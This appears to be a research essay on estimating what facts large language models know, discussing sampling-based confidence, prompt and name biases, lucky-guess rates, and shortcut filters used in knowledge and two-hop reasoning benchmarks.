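Researchers can calculate the probability an open model assigns to every candidate answer without generating text. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (Wu, Khan and colleagues, 2025) does this with 100 candidates per fact. Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, so researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* samples 100 answers per prompt and measures the model's confidence as the share that match its main answer.

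Counting works well for common answers but poorly for rare ones. If "Florence" appears in none of n answers, the 95% upper limit on its probability is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 31% for eight answers, 3% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000. A few samples are therefore enough to find a template's favourite answer, but not to calculate a ratio score. KaRR's threshold of 22, for example, requires baseline probabilities that average below about 4.5%, and eight samples cannot establish that.

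Wu and colleagues tried to avoid prompt bias by removing the template. They were concerned that a template can give away part of the answer, as when "[X] is elected [Y]" makes "president" more likely than "professor", although the relation covers both. To ask for Einstein's year of birth, they gave the model "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", usually with many more examples, and left it to infer the relation.

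Across four open models, this method answered 61% of facts from T-REx correctly when the models wrote their own answers, compared with 45% for handwritten templates. When the models chose among 100 candidates, the scores were 78% and 71%. The lead shrank from 16 points to 7 when the models had a list of suitable answers, which suggests that the examples helped partly by showing what kind of answer to give.

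The examples can bias the model too, because they show which answers are common. Replacing "Einstein" at the end of the list with an invented name would measure this bias, much as a template-only input measures the bias from a sentence template.

### Which answers can a model guess?

Many recent tests ask for names and dates, which are harder to guess than languages or countries. The formula for how many matching answers come from knowledge also gives the share of all correct answers that are lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest correctly with probability g, this share is

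(1 − k)g / (k + (1 − k)g).

The guessing rates below are invented:

| Type of answer | Guessing rate | Lucky share if the model knows 40% | Lucky share if it knows 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native language, mostly French speakers | 60% | 47% | 3% |
| Country | 10% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Year of birth | 2% | 3% | 0.1% |

If a model has learned only 40% of the facts, guessing could account for almost half of its correct answers about languages, but hardly any of its correct answers about years. When no answer is common, a template-only baseline matters little, but a subject-only baseline may still matter because a name can narrow thousands of possible answers to a few.

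*Inside-Out* relies on this difference to limit guessing. The researchers rated a relation as easy to guess if it has few possible answers and many subjects share the same answer. Of 24 relations, they rated only five as both hard to guess and clear about what counts as a correct answer. They used four of these, which were spouse, author, record label and manufacturer. They rated birthplace as unclear because a model could reasonably name either a city or a country. They also removed questions that contain the answer.

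The manufacturer relation is a risky choice, since in LAMA the product's name contained the maker's name in 81% of cases. Removing exact matches does not fully solve this. One remaining question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The recorded answer, "Volvo Buses", does not appear in the question, but "Volvo" also counted as correct. The name did not help much here. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58.

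The researchers drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the models' main answers were right for 21% of questions, but at least one of the 1,000 was right for 44%. The 44% figure is poor evidence of knowledge, because an answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers also note that some of these correct answers may be guesses.

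They therefore trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to recognise correct answers. In 9% of questions, it ranked the right answer above every other answer even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. They conclude that models encode facts they almost never output. Guessing from the answer prior doesn't easily explain this, since the model gave these answers very low probabilities. But the classifier might favour some answers, such as a famous record label, regardless of the subject. Scoring the same candidates with a different subject in the question would test for this.

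### How WikiProfile screens out guesses

Calderon and colleagues set out to separate facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall when asked. Their test set, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model has stored, or "encoded", a fact, they give it the text of the article up to the answer. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. They count a fact as encoded if more than half of the model's eight answers to either task are correct, excluding answers too vague to mark.

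To count as knowing the fact, the model has to reach the same standard on four questions asked without the article. Two ask for the object, such as the bassist who helped form the band Love and Money. The other two ask for the subject, such as the band that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

The last column counts facts that a model knows with or without "thinking", which means writing out intermediate steps before it answers.

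| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have stored nearly all of these facts and that their main problem is recall.

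They tried to remove guessable facts while building the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, picked out 33,709 possible answers from Wikipedia articles, under instructions to avoid any that a reader could guess. One example in the instructions was "South Africa" in a sentence saying that the airline Airlink is based in Johannesburg. The same model then checked whether the text allowed only one answer and whether someone could guess it from common sense, and about 36% of the answers passed. A later check for trivial or badly matched pairs of direct and reverse questions removed 31.5% of the facts that reached it.

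This process reflects one model's rating of what looks guessable. It does not measure whether GPT-5 can guess the answer, which would require giving GPT-5 the questions with key information missing.

Asking each question eight times gives some protection against lucky guesses. A model whose guesses are right 20% of the time has only about a 1% chance of getting at least five of the eight right. But a model that always outputs "French" for the name Jean will pass whenever French is correct, however often the researcher asks.

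The four knowledge questions are a stronger safeguard against guessing. A model might guess that Jean Marais spoke French, but it cannot work backwards from "French" to Jean Marais. Encoding is easier to pass by guessing, because the model only has to succeed on one task and sees about 100 words of helpful text. If GPT-5 works out an answer from the article without having stored the fact, and then fails the knowledge questions, WikiProfile counts this as a failure of recall. Undetected guesses would therefore exaggerate the recall problem, which affects the paper's main conclusion.

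Some evidence suggests that such guesses are not common. Gemma 3 1B receives the same text but completes only 14.3% of the facts, so most of the answers are hard to infer from the text, at least for a small model. GPT-5 is much better at inference, though. Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off in the encoding tests to reduce the risk that models would infer the answers. When they allowed thinking on the knowledge questions, models designed for it correctly answered questions about up to about 20% of the facts that the tests had classed as not encoded. These answers may come from reasoning, guessing or stored facts that the encoding tests missed.

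The multiple-choice results have a similar weakness. When given four options, models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues interpret this as models recognizing facts that they cannot recall unaided. But for the question about Paterson's band, one of the four options is Friends Again, which the question all but rules out. Running the options with the band members' names removed would show how well a model can do by elimination.

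### Filters in tests of two-step recall

Researchers now use partial-input filters mainly in tests of whether a model can combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) uses prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The model is meant to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. If it can reach the answer without identifying the singer, a correct answer is not evidence that it combined the two facts.

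Biran and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer without the starting subject or the first relation. They used the rest to study how models combine facts internally, not to measure the filter's effect on accuracy.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues did compare scores with and without protection against shortcuts. Their test set, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year someone was born. They used several kinds of filter:

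- They removed a question if its starting subject and its answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents, since a model might have learned to associate the two directly.
- Where the intermediate answer was a country, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess it from the name of the person or university, and removed the question if either model succeeded. This is a subject-only baseline run on chat models.
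- For each model under test, they removed a correct answer if the model also gave it when the question said only "the person" or left the first step out entirely.
- They removed answers in which the model listed several options or wrote down the intermediate step.

The third filter caught a question about the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year the Norwegian actress Turid Balke was born. Qwen 2 72B correctly answered "Albert Einstein", but it gave the same answer when the opening of the sentence was cut to "In the year". The wording of the partial input also matters. When asked for the winner of golf's Masters Tournament, the model answered "Jack Nicklaus" if the input mentioned "the person's birth year" and "Tiger Woods" if it mentioned only "the year".

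This filter is stricter than the one by Biran and colleagues, and it lowers scores. It removes a question only if the model also answered the full version correctly, so it removes only successes. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, and from partial inputs it can answer ten of those 20 and ten of the 80 it got wrong. Removing only the ten successes gives a score of 10/90, or 11.1%. Removing all 20 questions it can answer from partial inputs gives 10/80, or 12.5%.

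To measure the combined effect of their precautions against shortcuts, Yang and colleagues built a second test set without them, keeping nearly the same mix of question types. They counted only questions where a model knew both separate facts. Scores on SOCRATES were about a third of those on the second set. The two sets differ in every filter and in the questions themselves, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the partial-input filter.

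After filtering, GPT-4o combined the two facts in 7.6% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8.4%. The average hides a large difference between question types:

| Intermediate answer | Questions in SOCRATES | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Year | 6,975 | 5.7% | 6.7% |

Questions that depend on a year make up 96% of the test, largely because the document filter removed most of the others, so the low overall score mainly reflects how models handle years. The high score for countries comes from far fewer questions, but the models probably did not achieve it by guessing from names, because the name filter kept only cases where the name did not reveal the country to either chat model, such as Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel.

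When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it combined the facts in 92.8% of cases.

### Does the bias shrink in larger models?

There seems to be no published study that runs template-only and subject-only inputs on current chat models of different sizes and compares the results. The closest evidence comes from the filter that Biran and colleagues used, because the share of questions it removes is the share that each model could answer from a partial input:

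| Model | Questions answered from a partial input |
|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 10.9% |
| Pythia 12B | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.2% |

The share fell slightly with size for Pythia and Llama 2 and rose slightly for Llama 3, so there is no clear trend. These are 2023 and 2024 models without chat training, and the figures combine two kinds of partial input. A larger model may also be better at interpreting an incomplete question. If it completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it may have interpreted the sentence as referring to the song's performer instead of just guessing.

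Other results also give little reason to expect the bias to disappear. Correcting for the template helped Llama 2 7B about as much as it helped BERT-base. Name cues may even become stronger, since GPT-4.1-mini can identify a person's nationality from the name alone about three quarters of the time.

A larger model's answer prior can be just as strong as a smaller model's, because some answers are more common than others and a better model of text should learn this more accurately. But the prior should have less effect on the larger model's answers. Wu and colleagues compared 49 open models and found that larger ones recall more facts, which leaves fewer questions to guess. In the invented example about native languages, the share of correct answers that are lucky guesses falls from 47% to 3% as the share of facts the model can recall rises from 40% to 95%, even though its guesses are just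 as biased.

But as models improve, researchers also choose harder facts, for which guessing matters more. Even among facts it had encoded, Gemini 3 Pro without thinking could recall 84.6% of those from the most popular fifth of Wikipedia pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least popular fifth.

Wu and colleagues found that models gave fewer correct facts after instruction tuning, as did *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* Fine-tuning can also change a model's default answer, so a small base model and a large chat model may differ in bias for reasons unrelated to size. A fair test would use several sizes of one model family, all trained the same way, and prompt them for the same facts with real subjects, invented names and no subject. It could then report how often each model's wrong answers match its default, which would show whether larger models still tend to give the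 default answer when they do not know a fact.
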